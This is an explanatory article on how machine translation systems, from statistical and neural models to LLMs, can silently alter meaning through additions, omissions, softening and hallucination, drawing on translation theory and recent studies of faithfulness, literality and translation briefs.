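# When AI translation systems silently change meaning, and how faithfulness is measured

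## How machine translation works and how its meaning can change

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one human language into another. The input is called the source text, and the output is called the target text. Many people use machine translation because they cannot read the source text, so they can judge the translation only by reading the target text.

Take the French sentence *Le ministre a menti aux députés hier*. A translation system might give any of these English versions:

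| Version | English text |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The minister lied to the deputies yesterday. |
| With an addition | The finance minister lied to the deputies yesterday. |
| With an omission | The minister lied to the deputies. |
| Softened | The minister was not fully open with the deputies yesterday. |

All four versions are fluent enough to print in a newspaper. A reader without French cannot tell which one is right, because nothing in the English shows that "finance" was invented or that "yesterday" is missing from the third version. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used catalogue of translation errors hosted by the web standards body W3C, accuracy concerns the relationship of the target text to the source, and an evaluator can assess it only by looking at both.

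Google translates around 1 trillion words a month for more than 1 billion users, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026), a post on the company's own blog. That total covers Google Translate, Google's search engine and two tools that translate whatever is on a screen or in front of a camera. It excludes rival services such as DeepL and translations done in other companies' chatbots. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) quotes a BBC report in which Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, says mistakes are much harder to spot now that machine translations sound natural.

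The technology behind these services has changed twice. In 2006 Google Translate relied on statistics about how often words and short phrases occur. In 2016 it moved to neural machine translation (NMT), which uses a neural network trained only to translate. Today it runs on Gemini, a family of large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a general text-generating model that translates when instructed to.

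Research followed the same path. At WMT, an annual conference, teams submit systems that all translate the same unseen texts. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) subtitled their *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "The LLM Era is Here ...". A year later, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that all but one of the outside submissions used LLMs, a few of them in combination with the older design. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that the organisers had added for comparison. The organisers had picked news, speech and social media texts for their difficulty, and professional human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists several 2026 entries in which LLM "agents" divide the work, and one, for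 Northern Sámi and English, that still uses dictionaries and hand-written rules.

### Choosing one word after another

An NMT system usually has two parts. The encoder reads the whole source sentence and turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The decoder then writes the target from left to right. At each step it gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, on the basis of the encoder's numbers and the words already written. The software picks one entry, adds it to the sentence and repeats the step until it picks a marker that means "stop". (Real systems work with tokens, which are often pieces of words. Whole words are easier to follow.)

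Most LLMs have no separate encoder. The source goes into a prompt with an instruction, and the model continues the prompt one token at a time. Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, asked one model to translate each English sentence into Dutch and output only the translation. The prompt includes this restriction because an LLM can continue a prompt with anything, including remarks about the task. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, a study from the translation company Language Weaver, give an example where the source was only "1/3". The model responded with a note that a fraction needs no translation and a suggestion for how to write it in Japanese.

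Both designs share the same arithmetic. Call the source x and the target y, with words y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T, the stop marker included. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability of the second word given the source and the first word. For an LLM, x also contains the instruction.

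A shorter French sentence, *Il a menti hier*, has a three-word English translation, "He lied yesterday". The probabilities below are invented, and they assume that the sentence always stops after "yesterday":

| Translation | First word | Second word | Third step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He lied yesterday | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.432 |
| He misspoke yesterday | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.216 |
| He lied (stop) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.054 |

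A system that always picks the most likely word writes the faithful version. Suppose, however, that the training text mentioned many more politicians who "misspoke" than politicians who "lied", so that the second-word probabilities became 0.5 for "misspoke" and 0.4 for "lied". The product would then be 0.36 for the softened sentence and 0.288 for the faithful one, and the system would write "He misspoke yesterday" even though the French was the same. The formula uses the source only as one of the conditions on each word, and no term compares the finished sentence with the source's meaning.

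François Yvon, a researcher at the French science agency CNRS, says in Colliander's report that what is probably right is not the same as what is right. Yvon doubts that the technology can become fully reliable as long as it relies on probabilities.

Operators can also let the software draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities, usually through a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the system takes the likeliest word every time. At temperature one, it samples from the probabilities unchanged. With the numbers in the table, it would write "He misspoke yesterday" about one time in five, so the same sentence can be translated faithfully in one run and softened in another. Both settings are used in practice. Shterionov and colleagues ran one of their models at zero and another, GPT-4o, at its default of one.

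Some recent systems add a further stage. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write several candidate translations of each passage. LLM judges then compared the candidates in pairs, and the system kept the one with the most wins. On test texts from the 2025 competition, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate alone. A judge that sees the source can catch a change of meaning that the word-by-word procedure let through, but it is also an LLM and can miss such changes too. It can also only choose from the candidates it is given, so if they all contain "misspoke", the chosen translation will too.

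Running the sentence through a second system may be a weaker check for such errors than it seems. Shterionov and colleagues translated 3,000 English sentences from news, literature and poetry into Dutch with four models, then trained software to tell the results apart. The software easily separated human translations from machine output but had more trouble telling one model from another. This gives some reason to suspect that models share errors of meaning, but does not show that they do, because the experiment measured only vocabulary and style.

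### Why a fluent sentence can be unfaithful

Every factor in the formula depends on both the source and the words already written. These usually favor the same next word. When they do not, a word can be likely because it fits the sentence so far, and it will read naturally even if it has little or no support in the source.

Vasileva and Sim found a clear case in English-to-Dutch output. The English sentence called the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" a grave threat to peace, without naming a country. The Dutch had *raketprogramma van Noord-Korea* ("missile programme of North Korea"), which turned the sentence into an accusation against a specific state. One plausible explanation is that the system reached this error word by word, with each step making good Dutch. It wrote *het* ("the") where it could have written *zijn* ("its"), which left the programme's owner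 to be named later. After "missile programme of", the name of a country is a very likely next word, and North Korea is a likely country in news text.

Researchers have tried to observe this imbalance inside NMT systems. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) sets out the "low source contribution" hypothesis, which holds that invented output appears when the network relies too heavily on the target words already written. The experiment in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) fits that idea. The researchers provoked failures by inserting a marker for an unknown word into the partly written translation. They counted a failure when a translation's score for word overlap with a human version fell from at least 20 out of 100 to 3 or less. They then estimated how much each source word and each earlier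 target word had contributed to the output, and found that the source words contributed very little during the failures.

These failures were provoked, however, and failures in ordinary use may arise differently. The 2023 study proposes a competing explanation, in which the network keeps drawing on the same few source words at every step instead of moving through the sentence. In that case, the source's total contribution need not fall. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) reports that professional translators judged the output in its dataset to be detached from the source, but it does not claim that the network itself was detached from the source while writing it.

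For LLMs, the best evidence comes from *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026), which studied attention heads, the small network components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers gave each model five sample translations and then a new sentence to translate. In one condition, they replaced the samples with translations into the wrong languages. In another, they kept the right language but used random sentences, so the samples no longer matched in meaning. They then restored the normal activity of one head at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct next word recovered.

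Only five to ten heads, fewer than 1% of the total, made a marked difference. The heads that mattered for choosing the language overlapped little with those that mattered for keeping the meaning, scoring 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). Switching off either set damaged the corresponding ability. The study shows that an LLM relies on largely separate heads to write in the target language and to preserve the message. However, picking the right language is a narrower skill than writing fluently, and the study does not trace any particular translation error to a weak head.

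### What counts as which error

The main types of change are easiest to see on the sentence about the minister.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Content that the source neither states nor implies | The **finance** minister lied to the deputies yesterday. |
| Omission | Source content that is missing from the target | The minister lied to the deputies. |
| Mistranslation | Source content that appears with the wrong meaning | The minister lied to the **voters** yesterday. |
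| Softening | The same topic with less force, offensiveness or commitment | The minister was **not fully open** with the deputies yesterday. |
| Hallucination | Content unconnected to the source | The museum is closed on Mondays. |

If the French sentence is true, the versions with the omission and the softening are also true, since a minister who lied yesterday did lie and was not fully open. The versions with the addition and the mistranslation may be false. A checker who asks only whether the source supports each claim in the translation will therefore miss the omission and the softening. To find them, the checker also has to ask whether the translation includes everything in the source without weakening it.

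Addition, omission and mistranslation are fairly settled terms. W3C's *MQM Top Level (2020-06-06)* (2020) lists all three under accuracy, alongside over-translation and under-translation. It has no entry for softening. The nearest term is under-translation, but its meaning varies. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses it for skipping words that need translating, which would count as omission under MQM. Softening also overlaps with other error types. For example, a translator who drops "blatantly" from "blatantly lied" omits a word and weakens the accusation.

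Researchers disagree most about what counts as a hallucination. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) acknowledges that no standard classification exists and adopts a narrow definition: a severe error in which all or much of the output lacks support in the source. In the annotated collection it used, 323 translations met that definition and another 1,044 contained lesser errors, though these counts don't measure how often ordinary users encounter such errors. A looser definition, such as the 2022 survey's, would also count some of the 1,044 as hallucinations. The survey classifies a wrong name or a false "not" as an "intrinsic" hallucination, so "Jerry doesn't go" is a hallucinated translation of a sentence saying that Mike goes. Most evaluators would call that a mistranslation. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) extends the term differently,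 to sentences that the system translated but padded with invented content.

*HalOmi* (2023), a dataset for testing error detectors, comes closest to a usable procedure for identifying hallucinations. For each wrong target word, the annotator looks for a source word that could have led to it. The target word counts as a hallucination only if the two words share no category of meaning, have no semantic connection, and the annotator can't think of a reasonable theory of how one led to the other. A hallucination can be as short as one or two words.

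Each scheme classifies the North Korea sentence differently. Vasileva and Sim call it a "minimally detached" hallucination, the smallest of their four grades, in which a couple of plausible words have no basis in the source. The error is too small to count as a hallucination under the narrow 2022 definition. A *HalOmi* annotator could reasonably say that "its" led to "North Korea's", since both refer to the owner of the programme, and would then mark it as a mistranslation.

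LLMs have introduced new kinds of output that fit none of the older categories well. Vasileva and Sim put refusals to translate in the same class as long invented passages, because neither contains the source's content. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a collection of deliberately difficult examples, labels irrelevant, refused and incomplete outputs separately. Readers can recognize a refusal but may not notice an invented passage, so a study that counts the two together can overstate how much of the problem is hidden from readers. Error rates from different studies are comparable only when the researchers used the same definitions and chose their sentences in similar ways.

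In the Dutch example, if an earlier paragraph of the article had named North Korea, a human translator might have added the name on purpose so that readers wouldn't have to look back. Translators call this explicitation. Whether it is welcome depends partly on the translation brief, the instructions on what the translation is for.

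## What a faithful translation is and when adaptation is legitimate

Whether a translation may use "North Korea" where the source has only "its" depends on what faithfulness to the original requires. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) begins its short history of the debate over faithfulness with Jerome, who in 395 recommended translating "sense for sense" and not "word for word". Modern theorists ask what the grammar of the new language demands, what the readers need, what the client ordered and what the author meant. They have mostly stopped looking for one degree of literalness that is correct for every translation.

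### What the target language obliges a translator to state

Translators sometimes have to add information that isn't in the original. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson argued that people can express any thought in any language, but that languages differ in what a speaker has to mention. To translate "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator has to choose a noun that shows whether the worker was a man or a woman, and a verb that shows whether the speaker completed the hiring. The English sentence gives neither fact. Going from Russian to English, the translator has to choose between "a worker" and "the worker", since Russian has no articles.

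Formality raises the same problem. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) gives the example of "I am glad that you agree", a message from a chat between two women who are friends. A mid-sized LLM that was given only this sentence translated it as *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*. The bracketed "e" leaves the speaker's gender open, but French has no similar way to leave the formality of "you" open. The model used *vous*, which suits strangers and superiors, instead of the *tu* that friends use.

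An evaluator who marked every choice of this kind as an addition would have to reject almost any Russian translation of Jakobson's sentence. A wrong choice is an error, and a careless one if the surrounding text showed which choice was right.

Jakobson's claim that any language can express anything holds better for information than for effect. A translator into Russian could avoid guessing a worker's sex by writing "a worker, male or female", but this would make a plain sentence sound bureaucratic. Grammatical gender can also carry meaning. Jakobson tells of the Russian painter Repin, who could not understand why German artists painted Sin as a woman. The word for sin is feminine in German but masculine in Russian. Jakobson accepted this limit for poetry, which he said allows only creative transposition. In ordinary prose, context usually supplies the missing fact, provided that the translator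 has that context.

### Equivalence, purpose and loyalty

Eugene Nida, an American linguist who advised Bible translators, shifted attention from the text to its readers. *Toward a Science of Translating* (1964) distinguishes formal equivalence, which keeps close to the form and content of the source, from dynamic equivalence, which aims to make new readers respond much as the original readers did. One of Nida's examples is Paul's instruction to the Romans to greet one another with a holy kiss. Nida thought it quite natural that the English translator J. B. Phillips had turned the kiss into "a hearty handshake all around".

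Nobody can observe how first-century Romans responded to Paul's letter, so nobody can check whether the handshake produces the same response. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025) recounts Mary Snell-Hornby's broader criticism that the whole notion of equivalence is imprecise and implies a symmetry between languages that does not exist. Nida had promised only the closest natural match, not an exact one. In *The Theory and Practice of Translation* (1969), he and Charles Taber also proposed testing drafts on readers, for instance by deleting words and seeing whether people could fill them in. Such tests show whether today's readers understand the draft, but they cannot show that Paul meant a handshake. The handshake would misinform a reader interested in early Christian ritual.

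Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer's 1984 book *Grundlegung einer allgemeinen Translationstheorie* set out skopos theory, named after the Greek word for "aim". Under this theory, the purpose of a translation matters most, followed by whether the text makes sense to its readers, and then by how close it is to the source. A lawyer preparing for trial and a manager who wants the gist can therefore order very different translations of the same contract, and both can be good.

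In professional work, the translation brief states the purpose. Kayano and Sugawara treat three items as essential to any brief: the purpose, the audience, and the style and tone. Other items, such as glossaries, legal requirements, length limits and how far to adapt cultural references, depend on the job. The developers of MQM, the error catalogue, hold that evaluators can judge quality only against the job's requirements and purpose.

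Judging a translation by its purpose is a problem when the client's purpose is bad. A ministry could order a translation of a foreign report with the criticism removed, and skopos theory seems to provide no grounds for calling the result a poor translation. Vermeer answered in *Skopos and Commission in Translational Action* (1989) that the theory only requires translators to work consciously and consistently by some principle, which can be the strictest fidelity. This answer allows faithful translation as one option, but it gives the translator no reason to refuse the ministry's request.

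Christiane Nord, who worked within the same school, added a duty of loyalty in *Translating as a Purposeful Activity* (1997). The translator owes this loyalty to the author, the client and the readers, rather than to texts. Readers generally assume that a translation gives the author's views, so a translator who departs from those views without warning deceives the readers and misrepresents the author.

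Critics point out that authors are often dead or unreachable, and that the people to whom a translator owes loyalty may want incompatible things. Nord replies to the first objection that a text and its situation usually reveal the author's intention well enough. For example, the writer of an operating manual wants the machine to work. Her reply to the second is that a translator whose instructions would deceive someone should argue with the client and may refuse the job if that fails. This works only if the translator notices the conflict and is free to refuse.

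### Fluency and explicitness

In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Lawrence Venuti criticized English-language publishers and reviewers for prizing translations that read as though nobody had translated them. He argued that this fluency conceals the translator's decisions and shifts foreign writing toward the values of the readers' own culture, which he called domestication. The alternative, foreignization, keeps enough of the source culture visible to remind readers that they are reading a translation. Venuti was writing mainly about literature and cultural power, but his argument also applies to machine translation, where fluency hides mistakes too.

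One objection to foreignizing translation is that unfamiliar phrasing takes effort to read, and only some readers can spare it. Such phrasing does not help a patient reading a dosage leaflet, for example. In the second edition of *The Translator's Invisibility* (2008), Venuti answered that "domestication" and "foreignization" describe ethical attitudes toward a foreign text, not smooth and rough styles. On that view, a readable translation can still show where it comes from, such as through a preface, a note or a foreign word left in place.

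Translators also tend to spell things out. Shoshana Blum-Kulka proposed in *Shifts of Cohesion and Coherence in Translation* (1986) that they make the links in a text more explicit than the target language requires, because translating requires them to work out those links. "She was tired. She went home" becomes "She was tired, so she went home." This is called explicitation, and LLMs do it too. Vasileva and Sim report that "Al's was around the corner" became *il negozio di Al era dietro l'angolo* in Italian ("Al's shop was around the corner"), and they count the added "shop" as good practice. It is if Al's is a shop, but the English could also describe a bar, and the translator needs the rest of the story to tell which it is.

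Viktor Becher's *Abandoning the Notion of "Translation-Inherent" Explicitation* (2010) disputes that translation itself causes explicitation, arguing that differences between languages and translators' caution might explain all of it. Some of the best evidence for Blum-Kulka's view comes from Maeve Olohan and Mona Baker's *Reporting That in Translated English* (2000), which found that translated English keeps the optional "that" in phrases like "she said that" more often than other English does. However, a source language that requires an equivalent word could have influenced the translators. Either way, competent translators routinely make text more explicit, so a longer translation doesn't necessarily contain invented content, though automatic detectors can mistake the added length for invention.

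### Four questions to ask of any change

Each of these positions catches something that the others miss. Together they give a working test:

- **Does the source imply it?** A competent reader of the original would already have understood the added or altered content. For an omission or a softening, ask instead whether the target still implies what the source stated.
- **Does the brief permit it?** If there is no written brief, the setting may still make the purpose clear.
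- **Would the author accept it?** The author need not have approved the wording, but should be able to recognize the message.
- **Can the reader find out about it?** A note, a preface or the original word in brackets is enough.

A change that the source implies and the brief permits is ordinary translation, and it rarely matters much whether readers can tell it was made. A change without support in the source is legitimate only if the brief permits it, readers can tell it was made, and the author would not object. A children's edition of *Don Quixote* leaves out most of the novel, but the publisher ordered the cuts and disclosed them on the cover. The client's permission does not make a change faithful if the author would object to it.

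The table applies the test to four changes. The first three use examples from *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), and the assumed text is a modern novel for general English readers. For the last, the assumed text is a news report that quotes a French campaigner.

| Change | Implied by the source? | Permitted by the brief? | Acceptable to the author? | Can the reader find out? |
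|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives" → "Speak of the devil" | Yes, except for the name | Yes | Probably | Not without a note |
| "Ten *li*" → "about five kilometers" | Yes, by arithmetic | Usually | Probably | Only if "ten *li*" stays beside it |
| *Pipa* → "banjo" | No | Hardly ever | Probably not | No |
| *Sans-papiers* → "illegal immigrants" | Only in part | Depends on house style | No | Only if the French stays beside it |

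The best translation of the Chinese idiom "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives" depends heavily on the brief. Cao Cao was a Chinese warlord who died in 220, but in everyday speech his name matters no more than the devil does in "speak of the devil", so the English idiom is usually a faithful translation. It would ruin a joke in a novel about Cao Cao's own wars, however, and in a textbook for learners of Chinese it would hide the wording the sentence is meant to teach.

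A modern *li* is 500 meters, so ten *li* are exactly five kilometers, but translating the distance as "about five kilometers" allows for changes in the unit's length over the centuries. In a land deed, "about" would be a fault because it makes an exact figure vague. Yuan and colleagues contrast the conversion to kilometers with "He ran ten miles", which more than triples the distance.

Translating a Chinese sentence as "She is playing the pipa, a Chinese lute" would be explicitation, because it spells out what Chinese readers already know. Replacing "pipa" with "banjo" would change the setting to another continent. Some replacements lose little. Wang and Di (2026), in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, cite a Japanese translation of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* that turns a word for the underworld into "the court of Enma". This works because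 Chinese and Japanese readers share the belief that this king, known in English as Yama, judges the dead. People do not always agree on such cases. When Wang and Di had machine translations of the novel rated, the scores depended on the raters' native culture and expertise.

Migrants campaigning for residence permits in France have called themselves *sans-papiers*, which means "without papers". "Illegal immigrants" refers to much the same people but adds a condemnation that the campaigners did not make. "Undocumented migrants" is closer, but it would be too soft a translation of *clandestins*, a more hostile word. News organizations' rules for such terms may determine what the translation brief permits, but they don't change what the speaker's words mean.

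The same wording can be a legitimate adaptation in one setting and a mistranslation in another. Kayano and Sugawara studied the English versions of Japanese companies' reports to investors. In one report, an airline writes that *waku waku*, a word for excitement, is the energy that moves people and brightens the world. The official English version explains the word to foreigners and ends with a world "united in wonder", which has no counterpart in the Japanese. The company may make this change because it is both the author and the client, and can restate its own message as it likes. A translation system that added the phrase would be inventing content for an investor who needed to know what the company had written.

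### What changes when the instruction is only "translate this"

A professional who receives a text with no brief can look at the letterhead, ask the client or guess the purpose from experience. A model usually has only the text and the instruction, and it answers at once. Even researchers often give it little more. In the English–Dutch comparison by Shterionov and colleagues, the most detailed prompt asked the model to keep the original meaning and tone and to write as fluently as a native speaker, but it named no reader or purpose. The model's training then determines the choices that a brief would have settled.

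LLMs tend to stay fairly close to the source when they translate without a specified strategy. Yuan and colleagues tested them on passages from novels in 12 language directions, using three kinds of prompt. One gave no strategy, one asked the model to preserve the author's meaning closely, and one asked for a natural text suited to the target readers. For most models, the output without a strategy resembled the close version more than the reader-oriented one.

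Marmonier and colleagues measured the same tendency on a larger scale. They took 960 English passages from news, literature, social media and speech, with professional translations into 54 languages and regional varieties, and had two NMT systems and six LLMs translate the same passages. Their literality index combines six measures, including how many words can be matched between the source and the translation and how similar the grammar is. It runs from 0 for the freest translations into a language to 1 for the most literal. They first checked the measures on idioms, where a literal version is easy to recognize. For example, "I have other fish to fry today" became *J'ai d'autres poissons à frire aujourd'hui*, which in French refers only to frying fish.

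Human translations scored 0.582 on average. The more literal LLMs scored about 0.62, as did the NMT systems with their usual way of choosing words. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model from 2026, came closest to the humans at 0.594. The gap is small but consistent.

A freer translation is not necessarily a better one. When the researchers let the NMT systems draw words at random, the output became almost exactly as free as human translation, but the estimated number of errors nearly doubled. The index also cannot distinguish a well-chosen idiom from a softened accusation, since both depart from the source. The researchers excluded translations with high error estimates to keep nonsense from counting as freedom, but a translation with a single weakened word could easily pass that filter.

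All the LLMs also became less literal as they revised, when asked to produce two to five successive versions, each better than the last. By the fifth version, the two Gemma models were well below the human level, at 0.525 to 0.535, though fewer than a quarter of the runs went that far, so the later figures come from fewer passages. A user who asks a model to "improve this translation" is therefore giving it a kind of brief, one that allows the model to move further from the source without saying how far.

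When asked to improve the human drafts, the same models rewrote 87% to 99% of them, whereas human editors had changed about half (the paper gives both 42.8% and 52.2%). Human editors were more likely to change literal drafts (a correlation of 0.03), and the models were more likely to change free ones (around −0.1). Both tendencies are weak, but the models' tendency works against idiomatic choices that a translator may have made on purpose.

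A literal translation can still be unfaithful. Linguists call wording "translationese" when it follows the source language so closely that it sounds unnatural, and sometimes it loses the meaning too. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) contains 600 lines of film and television dialogue, chosen because a neural machine translation system had translated them awkwardly. The system turned "It's got good bones", said of a house, into a remark about its bones or legs, and "this dope watch" into a drug watch. GPT-5 did much better on the same lines. Annotators judged its version as good as a human translator's in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. But it still turned "I had an old bone to pick with you" into a botched Swedish idiom about having a horn in someone's side.

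Kunz and colleagues also found a clue to the cause. They gave smaller LLMs pairs of Swedish sentences, one from the NMT system and one from a human, and checked which sentence each model rated more probable. The best model favored the human sentence in 58% of pairs when it saw only Swedish, 49% when the prompt included the English original and asked for a translation, and 57% when the prompt also included five preceding lines of dialogue. The English wording pushes the model toward a literal translation, and the context of the conversation counteracts this.

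Models may also learn the habit from their training data. Slator's *Translationese in LLMs* summarizes a 2025 study by Yafu Li and colleagues, who found unnatural, overly literal wording in more than 40% of GPT-4's translations. The same problem appeared in over a third of the translations they sampled from data used to train models for translation. Telling GPT-4 to write naturally made the problem worse, but having it translate first and then polish the result cut the share from 43% to 25%. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates should not be assumed to hold for current models.

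### Putting the brief into the prompt

When a translation system has no brief, the user can write one. Merx and colleagues ran the largest test of this approach so far, with five open models and more than 50 target languages. They added a sentence or two about audience and purpose to the prompt. An LLM judge then gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100, one for meaning and one for how well it suited the purpose. Native speakers of five languages checked samples of the scores.

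For the Gemma models with at least 12 billion parameters, the brief raised suitability by 10.2 points on average and meaning by 2.6. Most of the gain came from informal text. Suitability rose by 16.5 points for conversation, but by only 2.5 for how-to instructions and barely at all for news. With a brief, 45.5% of the smallest model's output for Javanese was in the wrong language or wasn't a translation at all, compared with 7% without one.

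With a brief for a casual, sarcastic message between female friends, the sentence about agreeing became *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*. This version drops the *vous* and the awkward bracket. It also adds *finalement* ("in the end"), which hints that the friend took some persuading. The English doesn't support that hint, but the addition is acceptable because the brief requested sarcasm and was written by someone who knew the situation.

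In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, Lai and Li (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese, using four types of prompt in three languages. Two professional translators marked the errors. BLEU, in the last column, measures word overlap with one human translation.

| Prompt | Human score (out of 10) | Mistranslations in 12 translations | BLEU (out of 100) |
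|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.84 | 0 | 48.8 |
| Names a specialist role | 8.35 | 3 | 48.3 |
| Describes where the text appeared | 8.30 | 3 | 48.4 |
| Full brief | 8.66 | 3 | 46.6 |

Human evaluators ranked the full brief first, but it scored lowest on the automatic measure. Lai and Li attribute this to the use of a single reference translation, because a version in a different style overlaps less with it even if it suits the readers better. Merx and colleagues saw the same reversal, with two automatic metrics falling as the judge's scores rose.

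The mistranslations deserve attention even though there were only nine. All of them occurred under prompts that contained some extra guidance, while the brief's advantage came almost entirely from better style. If the nine errors were distributed at random across the 48 translations, the plain prompt would have none about one time in thirteen. This is weak evidence that extra guidance increases mistranslation, and reusing the same four articles throughout makes it weaker. But Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-4o for a reader-oriented translation. Its naturalness score rose by 0.33 on a seven-point scale, and its fidelity score fell by 0.16.

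Other studies that favor translation briefs measured appeal more than faithfulness. Kayano and Sugawara had ChatGPT translate statements from 33 Japanese companies. Professional evaluators found the fewest weighted errors when ChatGPT revised Google Translate's output according to a brief, and the most in the companies' own English versions. But the weighting counted a style error more than twice as heavily as an accuracy error. Eighteen English speakers then ranked the translations without seeing the Japanese, so they would not have noticed a missing sentence.

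Readers also don't always prefer the result. In *How well do Large Language Models handle Machine Translation?* (2026), 132 Czech speakers rated translations from Spanish higher when the prompts were simple than when they were detailed. The models were older (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3), which may explain the difference from Lai and Li's result, or the detailed prompts may have been worse.

The language a brief is written in can change the translation. In *Evaluating the Effect of Prompt Language on LLM-based Translation*, Bove, Di Cataldo and Maestroni gave GPT-5.1 the same instructions in English and in the target language. When it translated advertisements from Italian into Spanish, the two versions differed by about 30 characters on average with a bare request and by over 80 with a functional brief. Two users who want the same thing can therefore get noticeably different texts, and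 the difference may grow as their instructions become more detailed.

Most people will never write a brief. Merx and colleagues had the model write its own before translating, by reading the surrounding paragraph and describing the setting, audience and tone. These briefs achieved 71% to 80% of the gain in suitability that human-checked briefs did. But the model may infer the wrong purpose, which would affect the whole translation. A service could reduce that risk by showing the brief to the user. Even a user who can't read the source could tell that "a casual message between friends" is the wrong description of a letter from their landlord.

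## Added content, from invented passages to single words

A translation brief can specify which explanations readers would welcome, but systems also add content nobody asked for. These additions range from one word repeated dozens of times to a single adjective that a reader would notice only by comparing the translation with the source. Large additions are easy to find and have become rare in widely used languages, but researchers do not yet have a good count of small ones, which are much harder to find.

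### From repeated words to one extra word

The four grades into which Vasileva and Sim sort unwanted additions run roughly from the easiest to notice to the hardest.

Loops, in which the model keeps repeating a word or phrase, are the easiest additions to detect. Vasileva and Sim's example is a long line of the Italian word *aspetta* ("wait"). In an example from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an LLM correctly translates a sentence about a hotel into Chinese, then repeats the character for "trade" over and over. Readers can see that such output is broken without checking the source, and software can detect it by counting repetitions. One standard check finds the most repeated four-word sequence in the translation and flags the output if that sequence occurs at least two more times than the most repeated four-word sequence in the source.

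Fluent text that has nothing to do with the source is harder to spot. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* describes an NMT system that received an English sentence, with a few words misspelled, about the group Republicans Abroad. The Chinese output was about administrators' right to delete comments.

Recent LLMs still invent content when translating languages with little training text. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on pandemic information. One sentence in Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad, meant that surveillance measures would need an expiry date. GPT-5.4's English version began "The people have ten fingers and ten toes". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite turned a Kanuri sentence about Panama's face-mask rule into one about the Panama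 Papers and hidden wealth. This second error could be harder to notice because the sentence would not look out of place in a news summary.

An invented clause is harder to notice because the text around it is at least partly right. Gemini's English version of a Dinka sentence about drive-in virus tests kept the day of the month and the testing, but added that "they were all remembered in prayer". *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) asked models to translate text between French and English and also simplify it. Added information was the most common error, with 14 cases when a model did both at once and 10 when it simplified first. In a passage about monitoring a baby's heartbeat on admission to hospital, the model spelled out two abbreviations, which helps a lay reader, but also added that the test takes place when the mother arrives in the delivery room. The reference version mentions only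 admission, and a hospital may admit a woman well before she needs a delivery room.

The smallest additions are a word or two that suit the context, like the "North Korea's" added to the Dutch sentence about a missile programme. In an example from Wu and colleagues, "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence saying that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. In another of Vasileva and Sim's examples, "a view of the sea" became *una vista mozzafiato sul mare*, "a breathtaking view of the sea". Holiday listings often use that adjective, which probably explains why the model produced it and why few readers would question it.

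LLMs that write out their reasoning before answering may add more of this material. Wang and Di found over-translation, often unneeded cultural explanation, in 8.1% to 9.5% of the output of three such models on *Dream of the Red Chamber*, compared with 2.7% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. However, these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 74 passages, which would mean six or seven passages for each reasoning model and two for DeepSeek-V3.

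### Why systems produce content without a source

NMT systems learn from millions of sentence pairs, many collected automatically from the web. Some of these pairs do not match, and training on them rewards the system for writing text unrelated to the source. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) traced toxic output from M2M-100, a family of NMT models for 100 languages, to such data. More than one in eight of the hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language. The same toxic passages appeared for different source sentences and in models of different sizes, and the researchers found exact matches among the supposed translations in the web data used to build the training set.

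A second system can also repair less when it shares training data with the first. When one M2M model produced fluent text unrelated to the source, another M2M model often failed on the same sentence. Switching to a system from a different family worked better.

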